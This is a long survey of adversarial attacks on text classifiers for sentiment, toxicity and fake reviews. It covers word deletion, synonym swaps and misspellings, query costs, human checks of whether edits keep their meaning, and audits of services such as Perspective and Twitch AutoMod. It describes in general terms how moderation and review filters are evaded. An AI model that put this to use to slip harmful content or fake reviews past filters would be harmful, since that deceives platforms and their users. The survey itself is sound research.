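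The paper's proof for recurrent networks requires a memory of a single number and positive weights. The recurrent network in the paper's experiments had a memory of 512 numbers, and the convolutional network used dropout, so neither met the conditions.

Deletion can easily break the rule of diminishing returns, because an edit can do more harm after an earlier edit than it would alone. Suppose a max-pooling filter finds two equally strong phrases of praise in a review. Deleting one has no effect because the other takes its place, but then deleting the other removes the praise entirely.

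Word replacement can also violate the condition. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, tested a BERT film-review classifier and found a replacement that raised the probability of "negative" by 2.9 millionths on its own, but by 4.8 millionths after another replacement. Both increases are tiny, but one exception shows that the condition doesn't hold for that classifier.

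Liu and colleagues therefore developed a local search that can also undo a replacement or exchange it for another. When returns diminish, it reaches at least a third of the best possible score, or half under a mild extra condition. When they don't, the guarantee is weaker and depends on how far returns are from diminishing. These guarantees are lower than greedy search's 63%, but in their experiments the local search consistently succeeded more often than greedy search.

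### From deleting words to replacing them

Early attacks used deletion as one of several edits. Liang and colleagues collected phrases typical of each category and found the influential phrases in the text they were attacking. They then inserted phrases typical of the wrong category, misspelled influential words or removed them. To preserve the meaning, they removed only inessential words, usually adjectives and adverbs.

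Twenty-six attempts to move encyclopaedia-style descriptions into a chosen wrong category used an average of 2.5 insertions, 1.0 modifications and 0.6 removals. Removal alone was enough in one of the 26. In another text, one removal, one insertion and one modification lowered the classifier's confidence by 27.3, 17.5 and 10.1 percentage points respectively. None changed the category alone, but together they did.

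Samanta and Mehta automated more of the process. Their algorithm goes through the words in descending order of contribution. If a word is an adverb with a high contribution, the algorithm deletes it, since sentences usually remain grammatical without their adverbs. If not, it chooses a word from a pool of synonyms, typing errors that form real words, and genre words. Genre words are typical of the opposite opinion across all films, but within the film's genre they are typical of the review's own opinion. If the original word is an adjective and the chosen word is an adverb, the algorithm inserts the adverb before the adjective. Otherwise, it replaces the original word with the chosen one.

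On film reviews, this lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 74.5% to 32.6%, or to 57.3% without the genre words. Samanta and Mehta don't report how much of the drop came from deletion. The adverb rule can reverse a sentence's meaning by removing words such as "never" or "hardly". The algorithm did not reliably protect the grammar either. In one of their printed examples, it turned "an interesting 2 hours" into "an 2 hours".

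Most later attacks delete or mask words only to rank them, then replace or misspell the top-ranked ones. Samadi and Sullivan's study of review classifiers is an exception, since it uses deletion as the attack itself. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains that Liang and colleagues' method needed considerable human work, such as looking up facts to insert, and that replacement was easier to automate. Replacement is also more powerful, because deleting a favourable word only removes evidence, while replacing it can add evidence for the other side, and there are usually several replacements to try.

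Misspelling a word has much of the effect on a word-based network that deleting it would, but readers can usually still recognise it. Gao and colleagues point out that random spelling changes rarely produce another known word, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words.

Ren and colleagues' method, PWWS, also considers whether an important word has a useful synonym. For each word, it finds the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct class. To rank the words, it multiplies that drop by a weight based on how much masking the word lowers the same probability. Against a convolutional network on film reviews, ranking by masking alone reduced accuracy to 9.6% by replacing 14.4% of the words, while PWWS reduced it to 5.5% by replacing 3.8%.

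### What the search costs

Many papers combined a new search algorithm with looser rules about permitted edits, so it was hard to tell which of the two had raised the success rate. Yoo and colleagues kept the rules fixed. The table gives their results for a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews, with replacements drawn from the synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database. W is the number of words, and T is the number of candidate replacements per word, which is 1 for pure deletion.

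| Search method | Queries grow with | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | W × T | 53.9% | 118 |
| Gradient ranking | W × T | 53.7% | 94 |
| Masking | W × T | 55.3% | 232 |
| Leave-one-out | W × T | 54.3% | 238 |
| PWWS | W × T | 58.2% | 395 |
| Greedy, testing again after each edit | W² × T | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search with 8 versions | 8 × W² × T | 67.3% | 9,674 |

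Beam search succeeded 13 percentage points more often than leave-one-out but used about 40 times as many queries. It needed only 303 queries on single sentences from film reviews, so a thorough search is much more practical on short texts.

Random order did surprisingly well here, partly because it uses no queries for ranking. But with a larger set of replacements from another database, its success rate was 72.3%, compared with 91.9% for leave-one-out.

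Researchers have recently tried to rank words with fewer queries. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) describes a method that removes each half of a text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the score more, and splits that half again until one word is left. Finding a word this way takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries for a text of n words, or 16 for a 256-word review. On film reviews, the method needed 17 queries on average to find one influential word and 57 to find ten, while leave-one-out needed 231.

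But the shortcut often finds different words than leave-one-out does. In 583 of 1,000 film reviews, leave-one-out's top-ranked word was missing from the shortcut's top ten. In a full attack on Yelp reviews, the shortcut used 32% fewer queries but was 5 percentage points less effective.

In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) look for the most influential sentence first and then test the words within it. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, successful attacks on film reviews took 362 queries on average. The standard method, leave-one-out, took 425, and the halving method took 484 when the attack could change any number of words. The sentence method therefore saved 15% over leave-one-out, while the paper's headline saving of about 25% is relative to halving. On Yelp reviews the saving over leave-one-out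 was 3%, and against the language model Llama 3 the sentence method used slightly more queries than leave-one-out.

Faster ranking has a limited effect because ranking uses only some of an attack's queries. The film reviews averaged 215 words, so the leave-one-out attack used roughly half of its queries for ranking and the rest for trying synonyms. Faster ranking could save a larger share of the queries in an attack that only deletes words, since that attack doesn't try synonyms.

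### When only the verdict is visible

When the classifier returns only a label and no confidence score, leave-one-out gives almost no information, because deleting one word from a confidently classified review almost never changes the label, however much the word mattered.

An attacker can find the decisive words by working backwards from a text that already fools the classifier. Suppose deleting 30 words changes the verdict. The attacker restores one word and sends a query. If the verdict is still wrong, the word stays; if not, the attacker deletes it again. Testing every word once takes 30 queries and undoes many unnecessary deletions. The result depends on the starting set and the order of testing, so a much smaller set of deletions may exist. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes LeapAttack, which uses random sampling to estimate where the verdict changes and gradually moves the altered text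 closer to that boundary.

Recent verdict-only attacks focus on working with few queries. *LBA* (2026) samples possible edits instead of searching the whole space, and it outperformed earlier verdict-only attacks across six language models and four datasets. It used GPT-4o rather than human readers to judge whether the altered texts were comprehensible. *PivotAttack* also compares methods under a limited query budget, and its targets include small language models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B.

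Attackers can avoid most queries to the real classifier by training a *substitute model* for the same task. They have full access to the substitute, so they can use its gradients or test as many deletions as they like, then submit only the finished text to the real classifier. This works if the two models depend on similar words. When Gao and colleagues transferred misspelled texts between recurrent networks, accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%, even when the networks used different word embeddings. But these networks were closely related and trained for the same task, and a review site's classifier may resemble an attacker's substitute much less.

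Building a substitute is harder when the attacker doesn't know the real system's categories. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes a method that clusters data into coarse categories and trains the substitute on those.

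## What experiments on reviews found, and whether the edited reviews keep their meaning

The most direct evidence on word deletion comes from Samadi and Sullivan, who tested it on a convolutional network that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable. They used public collections of IMDB film reviews, Amazon product reviews and Yelp business reviews.

### A direct test of deletion

In a pilot, Samadi and Sullivan copied each of 990 IMDB reviews 100 times and deleted ten random words from every copy. The deletions misled the network in 12,873 of the 99,000 copies, or 13%. IMDB reviews average more than 200 words, so ten words are roughly 5% of a typical review.

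Samadi and Sullivan then checked which parts of speech the successful deletions contained. Of the successful copies, 81.7% had lost at least one noun, 77.5% a verb, 68.8% a pronoun and 68.4% an adjective. They concluded that the network is most vulnerable to losing nouns and verbs. But nouns and verbs are common, so random deletions often remove them anyway. If one word in six is a noun, about 84% of random ten-word deletions include at least one noun, whether or not losing it has any effect. A fair test would compare how often each part of speech was deleted in the successful and unsuccessful copies.

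For the main experiment, Samadi and Sullivan deleted only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and trained another network, a selector, to predict which deletions would make the classifier wrong. Each training example paired a review with a copy that had some words deleted at random. The label was 1 if the deletion turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The selector processes the two versions in separate branches, combines the results and outputs a score. Samadi and Sullivan then took 100 reviews, made 100 randomly cut copies of each, scored all 10,000 copies with the selector, and gave the 100 highest-scoring ones to the classifier. The table shows how many the classifier got right.

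| Words deleted | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 1% | 54% | 85% | 81% |
| 5% | 73% | 70% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 58% | 18% |
| 15% | 61% | 43% | 15% |

On Amazon and Yelp, accuracy falls steadily as more words are removed. On Yelp it ends far below the 50% from random guessing, because the selector picks copies that the classifier is likely to get wrong.

### What the deletion figures measure

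The 15% accuracy for Yelp means that the classifier got 85 wrong among the 100 most promising of about 10,000 copies. Those 100 may come from a handful of reviews that were already close to the decision threshold, and the classifier may have misjudged some of those reviews before anyone edited them. The figure therefore does not mean that deletion can reverse the verdict on 85% of Yelp reviews. The 92% for unedited text comes from a different sample, made up of ordinary reviews.

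The pilot gives a rough idea of how good the selector was. If 13% of random deletions mislead the IMDB network, 10,000 copies include about 1,300 that do, and a perfect selector could choose all 100 of its copies from those. The classifier got 27 of the 100 selected copies wrong at 5% deletion and 38 at 10%. That is two to three times the random rate, so the selector did better than chance, but it passed over most of the deletions that would have worked.

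It is also unclear how many words were deleted. Samadi and Sullivan describe the percentages as shares of a review's nouns, verbs and adjectives, but their formula uses the length of the whole review. For a 200-word review with 100 such words, 15% means 15 deletions by their description and 30 by their formula. In their example, a "1%" deletion removes four nouns from a review of about 115 words, which is more than either method allows.

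These experiments replaced words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, and the placeholder may never have appeared in the classifier's training data. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the placeholder, which wouldn't be there if a reviewer left the words out.

The IMDB result for 1% is hard to explain because deleting the fewest words did the most damage. Samadi and Sullivan suggest that the choice of words matters more than their number. That is surely true, but a larger random deletion is more likely to include the decisive words. It also removes more of the words that support the wrong verdict, which could cancel part of the damage, though it is unclear why this would happen only on IMDB. Chance may also have played a part. With 100 independent copies, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the margin is wider if many copies come from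 the same review.

Nobody read the edited reviews to check whether they still expressed the original opinion. A short Yelp review that has lost 15% of its words, all of them nouns, verbs and adjectives, may have lost every word of praise or blame, in which case there is no right answer for the classifier to give. The study is good evidence that removing a small share of the words can change how this kind of network classifies a review, but it doesn't measure how often that happens when people would still read the review the same way.

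### One changed word against BERT

Samadi and Sullivan left transformers for future work, and the attacks tested on BERT mostly replace words. The best-known is TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) tested on BERT, convolutional networks and recurrent networks. TextFooler ranks words by leave-one-out, then replaces the top-ranked ones with words that have similar embeddings. The paper reported that the edited texts keep their meaning and grammar and that people still classify them correctly, a claim that later studies tested.

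Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, which the journal *Expert Systems* published in 2025, noticed that many successful attacks change only one word. On short film reviews, this was true of 49% of TextFooler's successes against BERT and 66% of those of CLARE, an attack that takes its changes from a language model. They therefore measured how much damage each word in BERT's vocabulary can do. For a word w, they define

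κ(w) = share of correctly classified texts whose verdict changes when w replaces one word, at whichever position works.

The average of κ over the vocabulary is the chance that a random word can mislead the classifier on a random text. The robustness measure, ρ, is one minus that average. Computing κ exactly for the film reviews took 115 hours on a graphics processor, because it meant trying about 30,000 words in every position of every text. ρ was 83.8%, so an average word could reverse the classification of about 16% of the reviews. The most damaging 0.1% of words could each reverse the classification of at least 49% of the reviews.

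Xu and colleagues didn't test deletion, but their substitution results suggest how often it would work. They found that 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each reverse the verdict on at least 12.4% of the reviews when substituted for one word. Most of these words have nothing to do with films or opinions, so much of their effect probably comes from removing the word they replaced. If so, deleting one well-chosen word would reverse the verdict on perhaps one short film review in eight.

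The attack tries the 50 words with the highest κ in every position of a text. Among the versions that change the classifier's verdict, it keeps the one that is most fluent and most similar to the original. It succeeded on 93.5% of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly, which cut BERT's accuracy from 87.7% to about 6%. On a hate speech collection, it succeeded on 92.1%. Against DistilBERT, the attack succeeded less often on the film reviews (73.2%) but slightly more often on the hate speech (94.2%).

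These success rates are high for a single change, but two conditions helped the attack. The texts were short, averaging 32 words for the film reviews and 23 for the hate speech, so one word was a fair share of the evidence. The attacker also had access to the model's gradients, which were needed to find the 50 words. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and leak it to others, who could then use it without access to the model's internals.

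### Comparing model families

*Elephant in the Room* compares a convolutional network with two recurrent networks on Yelp reviews of at most 50 tokens. When HotFlip replaced one word, the convolutional network's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points, to 81.5%, while the recurrent networks lost about 4 points each. The paper concludes that convolutional networks are generally more vulnerable. But TextFooler affected the recurrent networks more, lowering their accuracy to between 70% and 74%, while none of its settings lowered the convolutional network's accuracy much below 87%. A ranking of model families based on one attack may therefore not hold for another.

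The type of text mattered at least as much. One TextFooler replacement lowered a recurrent network's accuracy from 78.8% to 49.9% on single sentences from film reviews, but only from 96.8% to 86.5% on the short Yelp reviews. *Elephant in the Room* suggests this is because restaurant reviews use blunt words such as "awful", while film reviews are more descriptive and their sentiment more ambiguous. The network had also trained on 407,000 short Yelp reviews but only about 8,000 film-review sentences, which may account for part of the gap.

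In Samadi and Sullivan's study, by contrast, Yelp was easier to attack than IMDB at every deletion level above 1%. Their film reviews were full-length, not single sentences, which may explain the reversal. A long review usually states its opinion several times, but it also gives an attacker more words to choose from.

In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) attacked a BERT model that classifies tweets as positive, neutral or negative. They ranked words by gradient and replaced them with synonyms, changing about two words per successful attack. They reported success on 5,046 tweets, or 64.9% of those BERT had labelled negative, but they also counted an attack as successful if BERT still labelled the tweet negative with less than 50% confidence. Overall accuracy fell from 80.3% to 70.3%. If those accuracy figures cover all 27,481 tweets in the collection, as the counts suggest,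 BERT misclassified about 2,760 more tweets after the attack, little more than half the number of reported successes.

The comparison of BERT with RoBERTa in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) is much weaker evidence, because neither model was working properly before the attacks and each faced a different attack. RoBERTa classified only 35% of the texts correctly to begin with. An attack called BERTAttack never succeeded against it, which the paper describes as complete resilience. TextFooler succeeded on 93.75% of its attempts against BERT and reduced its accuracy to 3%, which implies a starting accuracy of only 48%.

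Large language models seem much harder to mislead with small edits that aren't tailored to them. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which were given written instructions to classify spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, but not reviews. An earlier attack that adds typing errors, swaps in synonyms or paraphrases the text succeeded in at most 1.15% of cases in any test. Rewriting guided by feedback from other language models succeeded far more often, in 47% to 100% of cases for its more elaborate version.

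The low figure suggests that these models tolerate noise, which fits the finding that language models keep most of their accuracy on film reviews when whole classes of words are removed. But the failed attack did not search for the words on which each classification depended, so the result is little evidence of how the models handle carefully chosen deletions. Both models also date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

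*LBA* searches for the words that most affect the classifier's decision, and its targets range from BERT to Llama 2 and GPT-4o. It works backwards from a text that already misleads the classifier, so the useful measure is how much of a review has to change before the classification does. A large language model that misclassifies a review only after a third of the words have changed is far more robust than one that does so after two words, even if the attack eventually succeeds against both.

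### When the changed verdict is correct

A classifier that changes its verdict when "not clean" becomes "clean" is right, and counting this as a successful attack would penalise it for understanding the review. *Elephant in the Room* sets four criteria for a good adversarial example:

- it misleads the classifier;
- it is similar to the original;
- it reads naturally;
- people would still give it the original label.

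Changing one word in a review can reverse the opinion it expresses, so an edited review can closely resemble the original and still need a different label. Small changes to an image usually don't affect its correct label, because a photograph of a panda with a little added noise still looks like a panda.

For the human check, crowdworkers read short Yelp reviews that had misled a recurrent network and marked each one as positive, negative or impossible to tell. The reviews included 50 from each attack, half of them originally positive. The table covers the stronger setting, where each attack lowered the network's accuracy to about 75%. The TYC attack shifts a word's embedding, then replaces the word with the real word closest to the shifted embedding.

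| Reviews | Same sentiment as the original | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

The readers disagreed with the official label of 13% of the unedited reviews or could not tell, so 86% agreement is the realistic maximum for edited reviews. Measured against that maximum, TextFooler's edits changed or obscured the opinion in about one review in six, and TYC's in about half. HotFlip did even worse in a milder setting where it replaced only one word, with 44% of the answers matching the original sentiment and 40% giving the opposite. So making only a few edits does not guarantee that the original label still fits. *Elephant in the Room* describes the attacks as partly cheating, because they flip the sentiment of the review itself.

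None of these studies included the same check on reviews with words deleted. Unlike replacement, deletion cannot introduce a word of the opposite sentiment. But it can leave nothing to judge, so the "cannot tell" answer would matter even more. The fairest count would exclude edited reviews that people could no longer label and those whose sentiment had reversed.

### Asking people about meaning

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) applied a stricter test. They asked readers whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. In one of TextFooler's edits, a film that was "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly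 sappy motorbike". BERT classified the edited review as negative, which is a reasonable reading of the new wording.

TextFooler also added grammatical errors to half of the texts. Readers shown a mix of real and edited film-review sentences correctly told which was which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. The original measures how similar two words are by the cosine between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. It accepts any replacement that scores at least 0.5. The stricter version raises this minimum to 0.9, requires a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and edited sentences, and rejects any change that a grammar checker flags. The table shows the results against BERT.

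| Reviews | Meaning rating: original, stricter | Success rate: original, stricter |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |

Most of TextFooler's success had depended on replacements that people did not accept as synonyms. Removing the grammar check raised the success rate on Yelp only from 5.3% to 5.8%, but removing the minimum for word similarity raised it to 74.6%. Some harmless edits still mislead BERT. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's classification from negative to positive.

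Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT do not preserve meaning. They tested TextFooler, PWWS and two attacks that use a language model to suggest replacements, BERT-Attack and BAE. BAE succeeded on 31.5% of the Yelp reviews, while the other three each succeeded on more than 90%.

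For each attack, crowdworkers rated 100 replacements, shown with a few words of context, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hauser and colleagues treated a replacement as valid if its average rating was above 5, the score for "somewhat agree" that the meaning survived. TextFooler did best, with 24% valid replacements, followed by PWWS with 13%, BERT-Attack with 7% and BAE with 3%.

To get from single replacements to whole texts, they assumed that an attack is valid only if every replacement in it is valid, and that replacements are independent of each other. If a share q of replacements is valid and p(i) is the share of attacks that make i replacements, then

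share of valid attacks = p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

With q = 0.24, a one-word edit has a 24% chance of being valid, a two-word edit about 6% and a three-word edit just over 1%. The average over all successful attacks is about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues consider even these estimates optimistic, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes than one.

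They also found that TextFooler's sentence similarity check compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. Comparing with the original reduced the attack's success rate on Yelp from about 90% to 49%. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences reduced it to 11%. Subedi and colleagues' pseudocode for attacking tweets has the same flaw. One of their examples turns "pretty bad quality" into "awesomely iffy quality", which adds a word of praise to a complaint.

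BERT may be vulnerable to these attacks partly because they introduce rare words. On Yelp, the words that TextFooler replaced typically occurred 4,240 times in the training reviews, while their replacements occurred only 19 times. Deletion cannot add rare words, so this weakness alone doesn't make BERT vulnerable to it.

### Meaning and label are different standards

Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve meaning, which seems to conflict with the human checks of labels. In *Elephant in the Room*, 69% of the answers matched the original sentiment. Annotators in Xu and colleagues' study also judged that 69% of TextFooler's edited film reviews kept their label.

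An edit can change the meaning of a review without changing its label. If "the pizza was cold" becomes "the pasta was cold", the facts have changed but the complaint remains. Hauser and colleagues would reject this edit, which is right if the test is whether the two texts mean the same thing. But a sentiment classifier that now classifies the review as favourable is still wrong. The label is therefore the better standard for judging such classifiers, and a figure of 96% to 99% invalid attacks overstates how often BERT was right to change its classification.

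The label standard also explains why BERT can look robust in one study and fragile in another. Morris and colleagues allowed only close synonyms, and BERT resisted most attacks. The single-word attack can use an unrelated word as long as a similarity score for the whole sentence stays high. Annotators found that 93% of its edited film reviews kept their label, compared with 83% for CLARE. Multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its edited reviews that kept their label gives a rough rate of genuine mistakes: 87% for the single-word attack, 75% for CLARE and 50% for TextFooler. So BERT handles true synonyms fairly well, but is much worse at handling a misplaced word that readers would ignore.

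The wording of the question also affects the answers. Morris and colleagues argue that people rate two long texts as "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. Hauser and colleagues therefore showed readers only the changed passage, so that nobody could miss the change. This method works for questions about meaning but can give misleading answers about labels, because a reader who sees only eleven words cannot know that the rest of the review repeats the complaint.

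### What a fake reviewer has to preserve

All these standards compare an edited text with its original. A site's visitors never see the original of a fake review, so it makes no difference to them whether the two are similar. Morris and colleagues accept that attackers' requirements differ. In their example, someone distributes an illegally copied document, and its readers know it has been altered but do not mind as long as the content is still there.

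A paid reviewer has even more freedom, because the review is fake however it is worded. The reviewer can praise different features, drop half the adjectives or start again. If an edit turns praise into criticism, the review no longer works as an advertisement, but a filter that accepts it has still missed a fake review. The finding that few edits preserve meaning is therefore little reassurance to a defender facing paid reviewers.

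The reply is weaker for sentiment and abuse classifiers, because rewording a text can change its correct label. Even for fake reviews, success rates against film or restaurant sentiment classifiers do not show how often the edits would fool fake-review filters, which look for other signs in the text.

A similarity score also isn't enough to show whether an edited text still serves its purpose. Sultana and colleagues found that some of the rewritten texts in their spam tests were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Llama-3-70B, which they used as an automatic judge, still rated these fragments as highly similar to the originals. A spam message that gets past the filter without its offer or link earns the spammer nothing. Researchers could test an edited fake review by showing it to shoppers and measuring whether it still makes them more likely to buy.

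## Tests on commercial services and the checks around the classifier

Researchers ran nearly all of the attacks described so far on classifiers they had trained or downloaded. A company that sells text classification has its own model and private training data, and it can replace the model without telling anyone. Platforms also combine the classifier's output with other evidence, such as the age of an account. Both differences limit how far the laboratory results apply to a real site.

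### Sentiment services around 2018

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) attacked nine online sentiment services and fastText, a Facebook model that anyone can download. The attack ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's confidence score, which these services returned. It then misspells the top-ranked words or replaces them with similar ones. The table shows the results for the four largest providers, with the share of words changed in brackets.

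| Service | Accuracy on unedited full reviews | Success on full film reviews | Success on short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 85.3% | 70.1% (1.9%) | 86.9% (3.8%) |
| IBM | 89.6% | 97.1% (8.6%) | 98.8% (4.6%) |
| Microsoft | 89.6% | 100% (5.7%) | 96.8% (4.2%) |
| Amazon | 75.3% | 100% (1.2%) | 95.7% (4.8%) |

The full reviews averaged 216 words, so the attack changed two or three words per review against Amazon's service and about 19 against IBM's. Across the nine services, its success rate ranged from 66% to 100% on full reviews and from 87% to 99% on short ones. Long reviews were not much safer than short ones, and against Google, IBM and Microsoft, the success rate hardly changed with length for texts of up to 200 words.

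Readers still understood the edited texts, which was not true of many synonym attacks. Crowdworkers gave the correct label to 94.9% of a sample of edited reviews and comments, compared with 95.5% of untouched ones. They noticed only 30% of the errors the attack added. The likely reason is that most edits were spelling changes. A misspelling affects a word-based model much as a deletion does, so the results are also indirect evidence about deletion, although nobody removed whole words from the reviews.

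Some of the successes may be less impressive than they sound. At least one service, ParallelDots, could also return "neutral". The attack stops as soon as the verdict changes, so moving a complaint to "neutral" would count as a success. ParallelDots also classified only 54.5% of the short reviews correctly before any attack.

Li, Ji and colleagues report how long their attack took. Attacking a full review took 4.6 seconds on Amazon's service, 33 on Google's and 134 on the slowest, TheySay. They don't report the number of queries, but their algorithm allows a rough estimate. It scores every sentence separately, deletes each word of the most influential sentence in turn, and tries five edits for each word it changes. For a review with eleven sentences of about 20 words, where changing three words in one sentence is enough, that makes 11 + 20 + 15 = 46 queries. The attack needs more if the decisive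 words are in several sentences.

An attacker can avoid these queries by using a substitute model. When Li, Ji and colleagues tried this with full film reviews, only 15% to 31% of the edited reviews misled the large providers' services. These rates are probably a better guide to what a fake reviewer could achieve, because review sites don't show their confidence scores.

The companies told the researchers that they would fix the problem in their next versions. The figures show how these services performed when they were tested, and may not reflect what the companies sell now.

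### Perspective, from launch to closure

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. It trained Perspective on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated.

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested the service on 24 February 2017, days after its launch. They took nine insulting sentences from Perspective's demonstration page and slightly changed the spelling or punctuation of the offensive words. The changes lowered the toxicity scores from 79–91% to 2–20%, although the insults were still readable.

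They also added "not" to the same sentences, which turned most of the insults into denials but barely lowered the scores. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. Perspective's scores evidently depended far more on the insulting word than on the words around it, which explains why damaging that one word had such a large effect.

An edit that worked in one sentence tended to work in others, so an attacker would not need a new search for every comment. Nine hand-picked sentences can't show how often such edits succeed, but *TextBugger* reports a larger test. Perspective classified 98.7% of a collection of Wikipedia comments correctly. The attack then succeeded on 60.1% of them by changing 5.6% of the words, or about three words in a comment of average length.

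*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) describes great improvement in Perspective in the three years after its launch, while *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) finds no significant improvement since the tests by Hosseini and colleagues. Both could be right, because the 2020 paper is about harmless comments that mention a demographic group and the 2026 paper is about negation. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing it, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

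Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but only until the end of the month. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February and does not directly help users move to another service. Some Perspective users have already switched to general language models. In the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, on the support forum for the Discourse forum software, a reply describes customers who use a language model to sort posts according to each community's own rules.

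### Recent audits of moderation services

Commercial services still make many mistakes on text that nobody has edited to mislead them. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The table gives their results on Civil Comments, a collection of fairly long comments written by people. Half of the test comments were toxic.

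| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |

The services did worse on hateful statements that contain no slurs or threats. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated collection of such statements, Amazon's service missed 52% of the hateful texts and Perspective missed 75%. Someone who words hostility politely may therefore get past the classifier without attacking it.

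Perspective's result on ToxiGen also shows how much the threshold matters. Its *AUC* (area under the curve) there was 0.829. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. So Perspective usually ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one, but most of the hateful statements still scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more harmless texts.

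Hartmann and colleagues also found that the services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black". Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the tool that filters live chat on the streaming site Twitch. Unlike Hartmann and colleagues, they included edits meant to evade moderation. In December 2024 and January 2025, they sent around 300,000 messages to channels that only they could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages.

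Two further tests suggest that AutoMod relied heavily on particular words. When the researchers took 110 hateful messages that it had missed and replaced the ordinary names of groups with slurs, AutoMod caught all 110. They also had a language model write harmless sentences, some of them educational, using 20 sensitive expressions. AutoMod flagged 98.5% of these at the strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one, although Twitch's rules allow such uses.

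AutoMod depended so heavily on particular words that it was easy to evade by altering them. Shukla and colleagues made six kinds of small change to 50 offensive expressions, all of which AutoMod caught in their original form. With some kinds of change, it caught only 4%. It still recognised a few very common slurs after all but one kind of change, perhaps because Twitch had prepared for those in particular.

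Image moderation is also vulnerable to simple changes. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that such changes misled all three of the commercial services it tested.

The auditors also encountered Twitch defences they had not set out to study. Some messages never reached AutoMod, probably because an earlier, site-wide filter had removed them. Twitch also kept banning the automated accounts that sent the messages, even though the accounts stayed within its limits on posting speed, so Shukla and colleagues had to create 30 developer accounts to finish the study. They suspect that Twitch's anti-fraud measures caused the bans.

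### What else a review has to get past

Besides the wording of a review, a review site can check when the account was opened, what else it has posted and how quickly, and often whether the reviewer bought the product. It can also detect patterns across accounts, such as twenty new accounts praising the same restaurant on the same evening. After publication, readers and competitors can report a review, and staff can investigate it.

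Purchase records and links between accounts are stronger evidence of whether a review is fake than its wording, because an honest customer and a paid reviewer can write the same sentence.

Suppose a site adds up its evidence as a linear model does and withholds any review that scores 2.0 or more. A fake review gets 1.2 for its wording, 0.9 for a new account, 0.8 because there is no purchase on record, and 1.5 because several other new accounts reviewed the same product that day, for a total of 4.4. The author edits the text until its wording scores −0.5, which counts in the review's favour. This would be a successful attack in a laboratory test of the text classifier, but the total is still 2.7, so the site withholds the review.

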